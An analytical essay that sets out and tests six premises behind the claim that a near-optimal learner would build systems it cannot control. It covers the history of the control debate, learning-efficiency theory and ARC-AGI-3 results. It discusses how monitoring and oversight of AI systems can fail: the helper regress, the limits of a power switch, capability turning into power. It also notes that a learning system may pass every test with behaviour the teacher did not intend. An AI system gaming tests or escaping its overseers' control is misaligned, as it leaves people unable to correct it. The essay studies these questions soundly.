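# Whether an intelligence near-optimal in learning efficiency would necessarily build systems it cannot control

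## The argument and where it comes from

In the spring of 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, suggested that if human beings are already close to being the best learners possible, machines would have little room to surpass them in intelligence itself. Alex Towell, another writer on AI, replied that people could still build machines whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that they would be unable to steer those machines.

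The dispute applies to any builder, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that makes another learner. A learner is any system, human or machine, that improves at tasks through experience. Its learning efficiency, which many researchers call sample efficiency, is how much new skill it gains per unit of experience, given what it already knew. A near-optimal learner is almost as efficient as any learner could be on a stated range of problems.

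### Chollet's posts and Towell's reply

Chollet made his suggestion in a series of posts in March, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks, an idea from his earlier paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wrote that people are wrong to picture intelligence as a quantity without a ceiling, like height, so that a future machine might have an IQ of 10,000. Smith's reason for the ceiling is that even a model with unlimited computing power can extract only the information its data contain. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because polishing a ball that is already nearly a sphere gains very little.

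He conceded that smart humans "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet on an individual level". He also conceded that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, though he thought people could get most of these from external tools. The posts, as Smith quotes them, contain no estimate of how close people are to the bound and nothing about control.

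Smith takes the conjecture seriously, having suggested a similar one a year earlier, but he still expects machines to outdo people at many things. Anyone with the money can run more copies of a machine. Computers can also exploit what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for one person to grasp or pass on to another. Smith is writing about productivity, and he is optimistic. Towell had already combined the same two ideas, that machines can outdo near-optimal learners and that people may not understand how, and had drawn a much darker conclusion.

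Towell published his essay *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* in April 2026 on his own website and on sites for programmers. It reports no experiment and was not peer reviewed, so its case rests entirely on its reasoning. Towell spends much of it disputing that people are near-optimal in any general sense. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, a result in learning theory that no algorithm does best on every possible problem. A learner can therefore be near-optimal only for some range of problems, and he takes the human range to be the one our ancestors faced: keeping track of a few companions, chaining a few steps of tool use, and finding the way by a few landmarks. Two months earlier, in the academic paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) made a related argument that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains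 with subhuman ones in others, and that no single scale can capture this combination.

Towell also denies that a notebook makes up for a small working memory. People can consider about seven items at once. Someone who writes down 500 variables can look up any of them but can still relate only about seven at a time, so she will miss a pattern that exists only across all 500.

Then he grants Chollet the claim of near-optimality and argues that such an intelligence can write programs that learn, some of which will handle far more variables at once than it can. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. According to Towell, AlphaFold's predictions are correct and no human can follow the reasoning behind them. He considers this harmless because a chemist can crystallise the protein and check, and because AlphaFold does only one thing.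 He thinks people would lose the ability to check a system that works across all domains, and therefore the ability to steer it, "because steering requires understanding the trajectory".

Towell expects the reply that people will build tools to do the understanding for them. Such a tool would have to understand the system it watches, so its makers could not understand it either. A second tool to watch the first would have the same problem. Unless the chain ends in something people do understand, he argues, they are only trusting the machine.

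### The six premises

Towell wrote an essay and not a proof, and some of his steps are implicit. Set out one by one, they come to this:

1. The builder is near-optimal in learning efficiency.
2. It can still build systems stronger than itself in other respects, such as speed, memory or the number of things they can consider at once.
3. It cannot follow the reasoning of those systems.
4. Controlling a system requires following its reasoning.
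5. No helper or tool makes up the lack, because a helper strong enough to do so would itself need overseeing.
6. The builder will build such systems.

*Conclusion:* the builder will have systems that it cannot control.

Controlling a system here means keeping its behaviour within chosen limits and correcting or stopping it when it leaves them. Premise 4 has to mean that somebody or something the builder can rely on must follow the reasoning. Premise 5 then denies that any such helper is available. Premise 5 would be unnecessary if premise 4 required the builder to follow the reasoning personally, since no helper could matter in that case.

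Towell takes premise 1 from Chollet for the sake of argument and asserts premises 2 to 5 more or less outright. He never argues for premise 6. He sums up by saying that a near-optimal intelligence is "smart enough to build the thing that kills it", which describes what it could do. This summary also goes beyond the conclusion above, because a system can be out of control without doing great harm.

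The conclusion depends on all six premises. If premise 1 is false and the builder is a mediocre learner, it may fall behind its machines for a time, then become a better learner and catch up, so the loss of control need not last. If premise 2 is false, the builder can make nothing stronger than itself and never faces the problem. If premise 3 is false, the builder avoids the problem because it can follow a stronger system's reasoning after the fact, as a student can follow a proof she could never have found. Premise 4 fails if an operator can keep a machine within limits without knowing anything about how it reaches its decisions, and premise 5 fails if there is even one reliable helper. Premise 6 differs from the others because a builder can make it false by choice, by declining to build even if it accepts every other premise.

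Premise 1 also contributes less to the argument than its place at the head of the list suggests. It implies that the builder cannot keep control by learning much more efficiently, but it does not rule out enlarging the builder's memory or getting more time. Chollet's remark about external tools points to these options, and Towell tries to rule them out with the remark about the 500 variables.

The word "necessarily" makes the claim harder to prove. One believable case is enough to show that a near-optimal builder could lose control of what it builds. To show that it probably would, the premises must hold in most cases. To show that it necessarily would, they must hold for every near-optimal builder in every situation, so a single exception refutes the claim. Premises that each look strong can still fall well short of this. If each of the six had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the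 ones before it, the probability that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

Towell's evidence also concerns only human builders, whose working memory is limited to seven items. If an AI system were a near-optimal learner with an enormous working memory, the human limit would not show that the systems it built must escape its control. To show that, one would have to argue that any builder, whatever its limits, can make something that exceeds them.

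### Why the maker of a learner does not write its behaviour

Premise 3 sounds odd if you think of a computer program as a list of instructions, since whoever wrote the list should know what is on it. Computers worked that way for a long time. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a programmer had to tell the machine how to do a thing as well as what to do, in rules of "minute and comprehensive detail".

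In training, by contrast, the maker chooses a form of calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and usually starts them at random values. A training program feeds in an example and measures the error between the output and the desired output. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. In symbols, a parameter *w* becomes *w* − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with *w*, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over a very large number of examples. The chapter *Future of AI* in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes the result as a big curve fitted to a large dataset. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed while the system is in use.

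The maker writes the form of the calculation, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the parameters, and picks the examples. Nobody writes the final parameter values, which determine what the system does with inputs nobody has tried. The maker can print every value, but a list of billions of numbers is not an explanation the maker can follow of why the system does what it does.

A much smaller learner shows the same division of labour. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described an IBM checkers program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He explained that such a program scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors like pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the record of past games, and looks for the weights that would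 best have separated the wins from the losses, then plays on with those weights. The programmer supplied the factors and the method of revision, and the program found the weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had programmed it.

### The dispute before 2026

The mathematician Alan Turing had anticipated this ten years earlier, when he proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments (Turing, 1950). He noted that rewards and punishments convey little information, roughly no more than the number given. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that a very large number of solutions would do. A pupil may therefore pass every test with behaviour the teacher did not intend.

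Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, yet able to some extent to predict what it would do. The ignorance is an early form of premise 3. The ability to predict counts against premise 4, since a teacher who can foresee a pupil's behaviour has some control over it without being able to explain it, though how much is uncertain. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. He could explain the program because he had written it, but someone who saw only its replies could neither explain nor predict it.

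In 1951 Turing imagined a cruder means of control, in which people would keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Using a power switch requires no insight into the machine's reasoning, which makes it the simplest objection to premise 4.

Wiener's essay contains a reply to Turing's point, though he did not address Turing. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but no sense of where his limbs are, so he falls over. Similarly, people who have a switch but no timely information about the machine may not know when to use it until it is too late. Wiener feared machines that finish before their makers can judge what they are doing. His example was a learning machine, trained on war games to direct a nuclear war, that might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

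Wiener's obstacle to control is the time people need to understand a machine, while Towell's is the depth of the machine's reasoning. Wiener accepted that people might understand any machine "sooner or later", but denied that they would do so soon enough. That claim is weaker than premise 3 and easier to defend, but it leaves the builder with a remedy. A machine that is only too fast can be made to run slowly, or to wait for permission before an irreversible step. Extra time would not help a builder who could never follow the machine's reasoning. Wiener advised people to make quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine was the one they really wanted.

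Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from those by the programmer's rules. He remained critical in draft comments on Wiener's work (Samuel, 1981), calling the later Wiener's preoccupation with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

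Samuel may well have been right about where a machine's aims come from, but that would not settle whether people can control it. His program played by rules he had specified, and it still beat him. Turing had already pointed out the mistake of assuming that someone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The weak point in Samuel's argument is the "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can approve of the goal and of the rules for deriving others from it, and still be dismayed by what the machine derives.

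The statistician I. J. Good (1966) brought the idea of machines that build machines into the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition assumes that premise 5 is false and that the machine itself would provide the help. But people would have to know the machine was docile before they could safely take its advice on control, and Towell's regress starts from this problem.

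In a line collected by organism.earth, Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not take the condition as a reason to wait. A builder who shares this belief has a strong motive to go ahead before anyone has solved the control problem, as assumed in premise 6.

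## Learning efficiency and its upper bound

Testing Premise 1, that the builder is near-optimal in learning efficiency, requires a measure of learning efficiency, some idea of its maximum, and evidence of how close people are to it. Chollet supplied a measure in 2019 and suggested in 2026 that people are close to the maximum.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet's definition of intelligence applies only to a chosen range of tasks, and it distinguishes a learner from what it produces. When a company trains a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is its product. Brilliant play by the network proves only skill, which a developer can produce by supplying enough examples or by writing in the answers beforehand.

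On a single task, a learner's score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full formula is

I = Avg_T [ ω · θ · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

Here T is a task, θ is the level of skill the learner must reach on it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. C is a course of training that brings the learner to that level, and P_C is the probability that the learner goes through that course. Courses that fail add nothing to the sum, so a learner that reaches the required level only half the time scores lower. Avg_T is the average over all tasks in the range.

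Chollet measures the other three terms in lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does the task well enough is 1,000 bits long. If someone who could copy from the untrained learner would need to write only 800 more bits, then the learner already contained a fifth of the solution, and its priors, P, are 0.2.

Experience, E, is the share of the solution that training makes available, added up over the training steps. It includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a quick learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten of a hundred steps, Chollet counts only those ten toward its experience, but he counts all hundred for a slow learner that needs them.

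Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of a task's solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained learner and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes the share that these two explain, but his formula measures the share they leave unexplained.) In his example, a program is given two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one would have succeeded, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fit the training points failed on a new one. When the simplest program that fits the training data also handles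 new cases well enough, GD is zero, and mastering the task adds nothing to a learner's score.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so the first is twice as efficient.

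Nobody can calculate these numbers for a person, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. How efficient people appear also depends on which of their innate advantages are counted as priors, which lower the score. Chollet counts innate assumptions about objects, small numbers and space as priors, but treats innate learning strategies as part of intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, and that our innate ability to navigate in two dimensions could go on either side of it.

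Some readers also doubt that this measures intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficiency at acquiring skill is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. The objection does not affect Premise 1, which concerns learning efficiency whether or not that counts as intelligence. But Chollet's formula leaves out the computation, time and energy a learner uses, so a learner could be near-optimal by this measure and still be slow.

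### A game with a known limit

The formula comes without a maximum value. A simpler problem shows how one can arise.

Someone has picked one of 1,024 rules at random, each equally likely, and a learner has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Nine answers can come out in only 2⁹ = 512 ways, too few to distinguish 1,024 rules. Ten answers can come out in 1,024 ways, which is just enough if each question splits the remaining rules in half. A strategy that identifies some rules in fewer than ten questions needs more than ten for others, and no strategy can average fewer than ten.

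A learner that tries the rules one at a time ("Is it rule 1? Is it rule 2?") needs about 512 questions on average. A learner that needs 11 saves about 501 of them, and the best possible learner saves only one more. That small final gain is what Chollet means by polishing a ball that is already nearly round.

The limit depends on the problem as much as on the learner. If a learner already knows that three-quarters of the 1,024 rules are impossible, 256 remain and eight yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. It needs fewer questions because it started with more knowledge, not because it learns more efficiently. This is why Chollet puts priors in the denominator of his measure of intelligence.

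A small gain in efficiency can also make a large difference to results. If both learners get exactly ten questions, the perfect one always knows the rule at the end, while the other may be left with two candidates and have to guess, in which case it is wrong half the time. When experience is scarce or hard to get, the last small gain may be worth having.

### Solomonoff induction

In the game, the learner knows in advance which rules are possible and how likely each one is. Outside games, learners aren't given such a list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that includes every pattern a computer could produce, and a way to weight them. Towell names this method, Solomonoff induction, as the theoretical optimum for the kind of efficiency Chollet has in mind.

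The method predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a form into which one can translate any observations. It begins by fixing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Then it goes like this:

1. Take every program whose output begins with the digits seen so far.
2. Give each program the weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
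3. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1. Scaled so that they sum to one, the two totals are the predicted probabilities.
4. When the next digit arrives, strike out the programs that got it wrong and start again.

Suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 12 bits long and prints 01 for ever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The first is eight bits shorter, so it has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, and the predicted probability that the next digit is 0 is 256/257, or 99.6 per cent. If the next digit is 1, the first program is ruled out and the second gets all the weight.

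*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the procedure combines two much older pieces of advice. Epicurus taught that one should keep every theory that fits the facts, and William of Ockham is famous for preferring the simplest. Solomonoff keeps them all but trusts the simpler ones more. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical random thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than itself.

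Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor learns quickly whenever the source of the data is simple. At each step, take the difference between the probability it gives and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over a sequence of any length, obeys the bound

Σ (squared error) < (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where K(μ) is the complexity of the true source, μ, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. (I leave aside a constant that depends on the choice of machine.) If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is below about 347, however long the predictor goes on. On average, then, its forecasts can be wrong by ten percentage points or more only about 35,000 times in an endless series.

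Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's predictor with one that knows the true probabilities from the start. Suppose the informed predictor makes a million mistakes on a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, because the source is partly random. By Hutter's bound, Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than about 38,000 additional mistakes, or less than 4 per cent more. It does almost as well as the informed predictor despite starting with no knowledge of the source, which is a good reason to treat it as an ideal.

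### What the ideal cannot settle

No real learner can match Solomonoff's predictor. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify them all, so a learner can only approximate the sum in step 3. Nobody knows how close a physical learner could get to the predictor, so people might fall well short of it and still be about as efficient as a physical learner can be.

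The result also depends on the choice of machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that, for any string, someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this affects prediction only to a limited extent. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine shifts the error bounds only by a constant. That constant hardly matters over an endless sequence, but if it is large, it might matter over the amount of data in a human lifetime.

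A badly chosen machine does much more damage to a learner that acts than to one that only predicts. Hutter had extended Solomonoff's predictor into a theoretical agent called AIXI, which weights possible worlds by their simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine under which AIXI gives great weight to a world where any departure from some fixed pattern of behaviour leads to "hell", meaning zero reward for ever. As long as the pattern brings in some reward, AIXI sticks to it and so never finds out that there is no hell.

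For example, the pattern might be to predict the digits of a sequence and get only every third one right. AIXI would do this indefinitely and score worse than someone tossing a coin. For any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, Leike and Hutter can find a machine relative to which that behaviour counts as almost maximally intelligent. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and they know of no agreed way to pick out the "natural" machines.

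More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good long-run results, whichever reference machine defines its prior, must sometimes do things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

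This matters for premise 1 because a builder is an agent. Its choices about which experiments to run and which systems to make determine what it will learn. "Near-optimal" has a fairly stable meaning for passive prediction, but it means little for a builder until someone specifies the possible worlds and how likely each one is.

The No Free Lunch theorem, which Towell uses against Chollet, supports the same conclusion. Suppose that after three binary digits, every possible continuation is equally likely. The next digit is 0 in half of the cases, whatever the first three were, so no predictor does better than one that always predicts 0. A learner can beat chance only if some patterns are more common than others and its assumptions favour the common ones. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit by assuming that simple patterns are more likely.

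Chollet made much the same point himself in a 2019 paper, a similarity Towell understates. He noted that the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, while our universe contains only some of them, and used it to argue that human intelligence is highly specialised. He compared intelligence to physical fitness: a very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but would die at once on the surface of Venus.

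Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no learner can be simple, practical and good at nearly everything. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs a copy of it and prints the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, yet the program is hardly longer than the predictor, since it needs only a few extra instructions to flip the answer.

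It follows that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. To learn all sequences up to complexity *n*, a predictor must have a complexity of about *n* or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences, though not every moderately complex one. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with only 0s. Legg also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved about sufficiently complex predictors, and therefore about powerful learners in general.

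Legg's construction implies that if a computer program could capture how a builder makes predictions, the builder could make a machine whose next move it always predicts wrongly. It would do this by attaching a copy of its own predictor to a device that reverses the answer. The machine need not be a better learner than the builder, and the builder could explain exactly how it works. Failing to predict a system therefore doesn't prove that one cannot explain it, so premise 3 needs more support than this.

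### How close people come

In the game with 1,024 rules, the limit is easy to calculate. For most of what people learn, nobody knows the minimum experience needed, so we cannot directly measure how much more efficient people could be. We can investigate this indirectly by comparing people's answers with the best possible answer, in problems where mathematicians can work it out, or by looking for another learner that needs less experience than people do.

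Chollet's 2019 paper gives examples of the former. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of points. With only a few points on a flat map, people find nearly optimal routes, in time roughly proportional to the number of points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People are also excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

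These tests measure skill rather than learning, so they bear on premise 1 only indirectly. But they suggest that human abilities are close to the best possible in some areas, mostly navigation and handling objects, and poor in others. Chollet did not conclude that people had reached a limit in general, and wrote then that there was "no *a priori* reason" to take human efficiency as an upper bound.

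ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. A player, human or machine, has to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it uses. Since each action gives the player a little experience of the game, counting actions roughly measures learning efficiency.

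ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation that runs the tests recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco to set a human standard. They attended 90-minute sessions, earned extra for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. The standard for each level of a game is now the median number of actions among players who completed that level. The foundation previously used the second-best player's number, but found that this rewarded luck, because a player could take the quickest route by chance, before they could know it was the quickest.

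ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games. That is true of people as a group, since the foundation dropped or revised any game that was too difficult. But individuals succeeded in only 42 per cent of their attempts at the 25 public games (145 of 342, adding up the published figures). All 10 people who tried the easiest game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved the hardest. With this much variation, the typical person is unlikely to be near any limit on these games, though a few of the best players could be.

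In April 2026, Towell treated ARC scores as evidence in Chollet's favour. He put people at about 85 per cent and AI systems significantly lower, despite their vastly greater data and computing power. His remark is now out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for a model that learns the benchmark's games about as efficiently as people do, and by one measure more efficiently.

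The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, and the scores were very different. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model can carry over from one step to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's best score with it was 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long records so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9 per cent.

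Only the Standard result allows a fair comparison with earlier models. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness.

In the Provider Adapter runs, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used 51.7 per cent fewer per level. The foundation says it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. If another learner can learn with half the experience, the median human player was not close to the limit of learning efficiency.

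This inference calls for caution because Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and Astra had far more knowledge before seeing its first game than any player had. The designers tried to make the games require only basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space, but they could not stop a model from using whatever else it had learned. Astra's priors might account for much of the saving. The action count also depends on both learning and execution, because a player who understands the rules may still waste moves through poor planning.

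The same model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in the other, which let it keep more of its earlier reasoning, so the scores measure memory as well as the ability to turn experience into skill. The human participants had no scratch pad, and it would be useful to know how many actions they would have saved with a pencil and paper.

The median player is also not quite the right comparison, because Chollet's claim in 2026 was about smart humans. Someone who needs half as many actions as the median would match Astra's average, and such people may exist. The games are a narrow sample of what people learn, since they have fixed rules and definite goals. This is one reason ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is as general a learner as a human. People might still look very efficient if we measured energy instead of experience. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to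 run a brain for a full session would cost about 0.6 cents.

The evidence does not show that people are near-optimal learners in general, and on the one recent test that counts experience directly, the typical person seems to be well short of the limit. Chollet's claim remains possible for some people on some range of problems, such as finding short routes on a map. This evidence weakens premise 1 for human builders, but they have little reason to expect to catch up with their machines. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between one OpenAI model and a later one, and there is no sign that people are improving nearly as fast. If the trend continues, the first builder that clearly satisfies premise 1 may be an AI system.

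## Building a system stronger than its builder

Suppose a builder has reached the limit of learning efficiency and cannot get any more skill out of the experience it has. According to premise 2, it can still build a machine stronger than itself, and according to premise 3, it will be unable to follow that machine's reasoning. Premise 2 is much easier to defend, because the argument for it requires little more than arithmetic.

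### Equal efficiency, unequal results

In a larger version of the guessing game, there are 2⁴⁰ possible rules (about 1.1 trillion) instead of 1,024, and each rule now sorts objects into two groups. Two learners see the same forty objects, each labeled with its group, and only one rule fits all forty labels. No learner could reliably identify the rule from fewer labels, so none could learn more efficiently than these two.

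The learners now have enough information to identify the rule, but they still have to find it. Unless the rules have some structure that allows a shortcut, they have to test each rule on the list against the answers. Testing the whole list would take about 35,000 years for a learner that tests one rule a second, and about 13 days for one that tests a million a second. Chollet's formula gives both learners the same score, even though one is a million times faster, because it measures experience and ignores computing time.

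A limit on learning efficiency therefore does not limit capability, meaning what a system can do regardless of the experience, speed, memory or hardware required. If a near-optimal builder makes a faster copy of itself, it satisfies premise 2 without increasing intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Copies can substitute for speed. A million slow learners, each with its own part of the list, would also finish in 13 days, provided someone collects the results. Recall also matters, because a learner that retains only twenty of the forty answers still has about a million rules that fit them. Plentiful data can make up for poor efficiency. A learner that wastes half its questions needs eighty answers instead of forty, which hardly matters if answers are easy to get. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they can know more than any person even if they learn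 less from each page.

The machine need not be stronger at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's list of human weaknesses compared with machines includes very limited working memory, slow arithmetic and rapid loss of skills. Advantages like these are enough for premise 2, though for Towell's purposes they have to matter to control.

### Capability and power

Finding the rule may not enable a learner to do anything. If the rule is the combination of a safe, the learner still has to get to the safe. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case against fears of superintelligence on this difference between knowing and being able to act. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters about AI, and that people have always gained it mainly through technology. Modern humans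 differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The usual argument is that greater capability brings greater power, which leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step by keeping capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. If that works, premise 2 can be true and fairly harmless. A machine that tests a million rules a second but has no connection to anything outside its room is stronger than its builder and has very little power. But builders usually want their systems to do useful work, which requires giving them some access to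 the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. This is hard to refute, because a person with an AI system can always copy its answer. They admit that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The pair then plays as well as the machine, but the person may not understand any of the moves and, for the purposes of premise 3, is no better off than a spectator.

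### The exchange of 2017

Chollet had already written about minds that design stronger minds in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argued that no individual will ever create superhuman AI. If it comes, civilisation as a whole will have created it over a very long time, using books, mathematics and computers. He thought that a superhuman AI, like an individual human, would be unable to design something greater than itself. Yudkowsky replied that this follows only if no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has, and he cited games as counterexamples. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many generations, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero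 surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. He also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum. He argued that people pool their thinking badly because speech carries information between brains so slowly.

Go suits Yudkowsky's argument because a computer can play complete games very quickly without needing anything from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this self-play with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction but took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could collect experience on real roads. In the guessing game, I assumed that the forty answers were already available. If each answer requires a week-long experiment that depends on the one before, both learners will wait forty weeks for the answers, however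 fast one of them learns.

This is close to Chollet's other argument, that recursive improvement runs into bottlenecks. In an interview on the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agreed that one can speed up any problem-solving process, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His essay went further, claiming that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling and guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of fifty. Neither had measured this effect. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who discussed the essay on his blog, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains individuals' great influence, but thought that a larger and faster population of average minds would still speed up scientific discovery.

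They disagreed most about how quickly machines could go on improving machines, but premise 2 requires only one step. Chollet practically grants that step in his essay, since he expected civilisation to produce AI more intelligent than a single human. But a system can be stronger than any one person and still weaker than the civilisation that built it. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than all its builders together, but only at Go.

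The line between the builder and its tools is also hard to draw. Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that in nearly every field where engineers design new tools, they already depend on programs for calculations no human could do. If the builder includes all its existing machines, a new system must outperform the builder and those machines combined to satisfy premise 2, which is much harder than outperforming the builder alone. It will still do so in some tasks, unless every existing machine is already as fast as physics permits.

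### What a notebook cannot do

Chollet replied in 2026 that people can get most of a machine's advantages from external tools. He is right about the guessing game, since someone who can write a short search program also gets the 13 days, and anyone can keep forty answers in a notebook without losing any.

Towell objected that someone who can relate only about seven variables at a time cannot see a pattern spread across all 500 variables in a notebook.

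His number comes from the psychologist George Miller, who reported in 1956 that people can repeat back about seven items they have just heard. That measures storage, which Towell says is not the point. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people are kept from rehearsing or grouping the items. The best support for Towell comes from an experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), who asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another's influence. Most managed three variables, four were difficult, and with five they did no better than chance. So there is a limit of the kind Towell needs, though it is probably lower than seven.

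People get round the limit on working memory by grouping items. K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues (1980) trained a student whose memory span rose from about seven digits to about eighty. He was a runner and stored groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. He had learned to pack more into each item, but his working memory had not grown.

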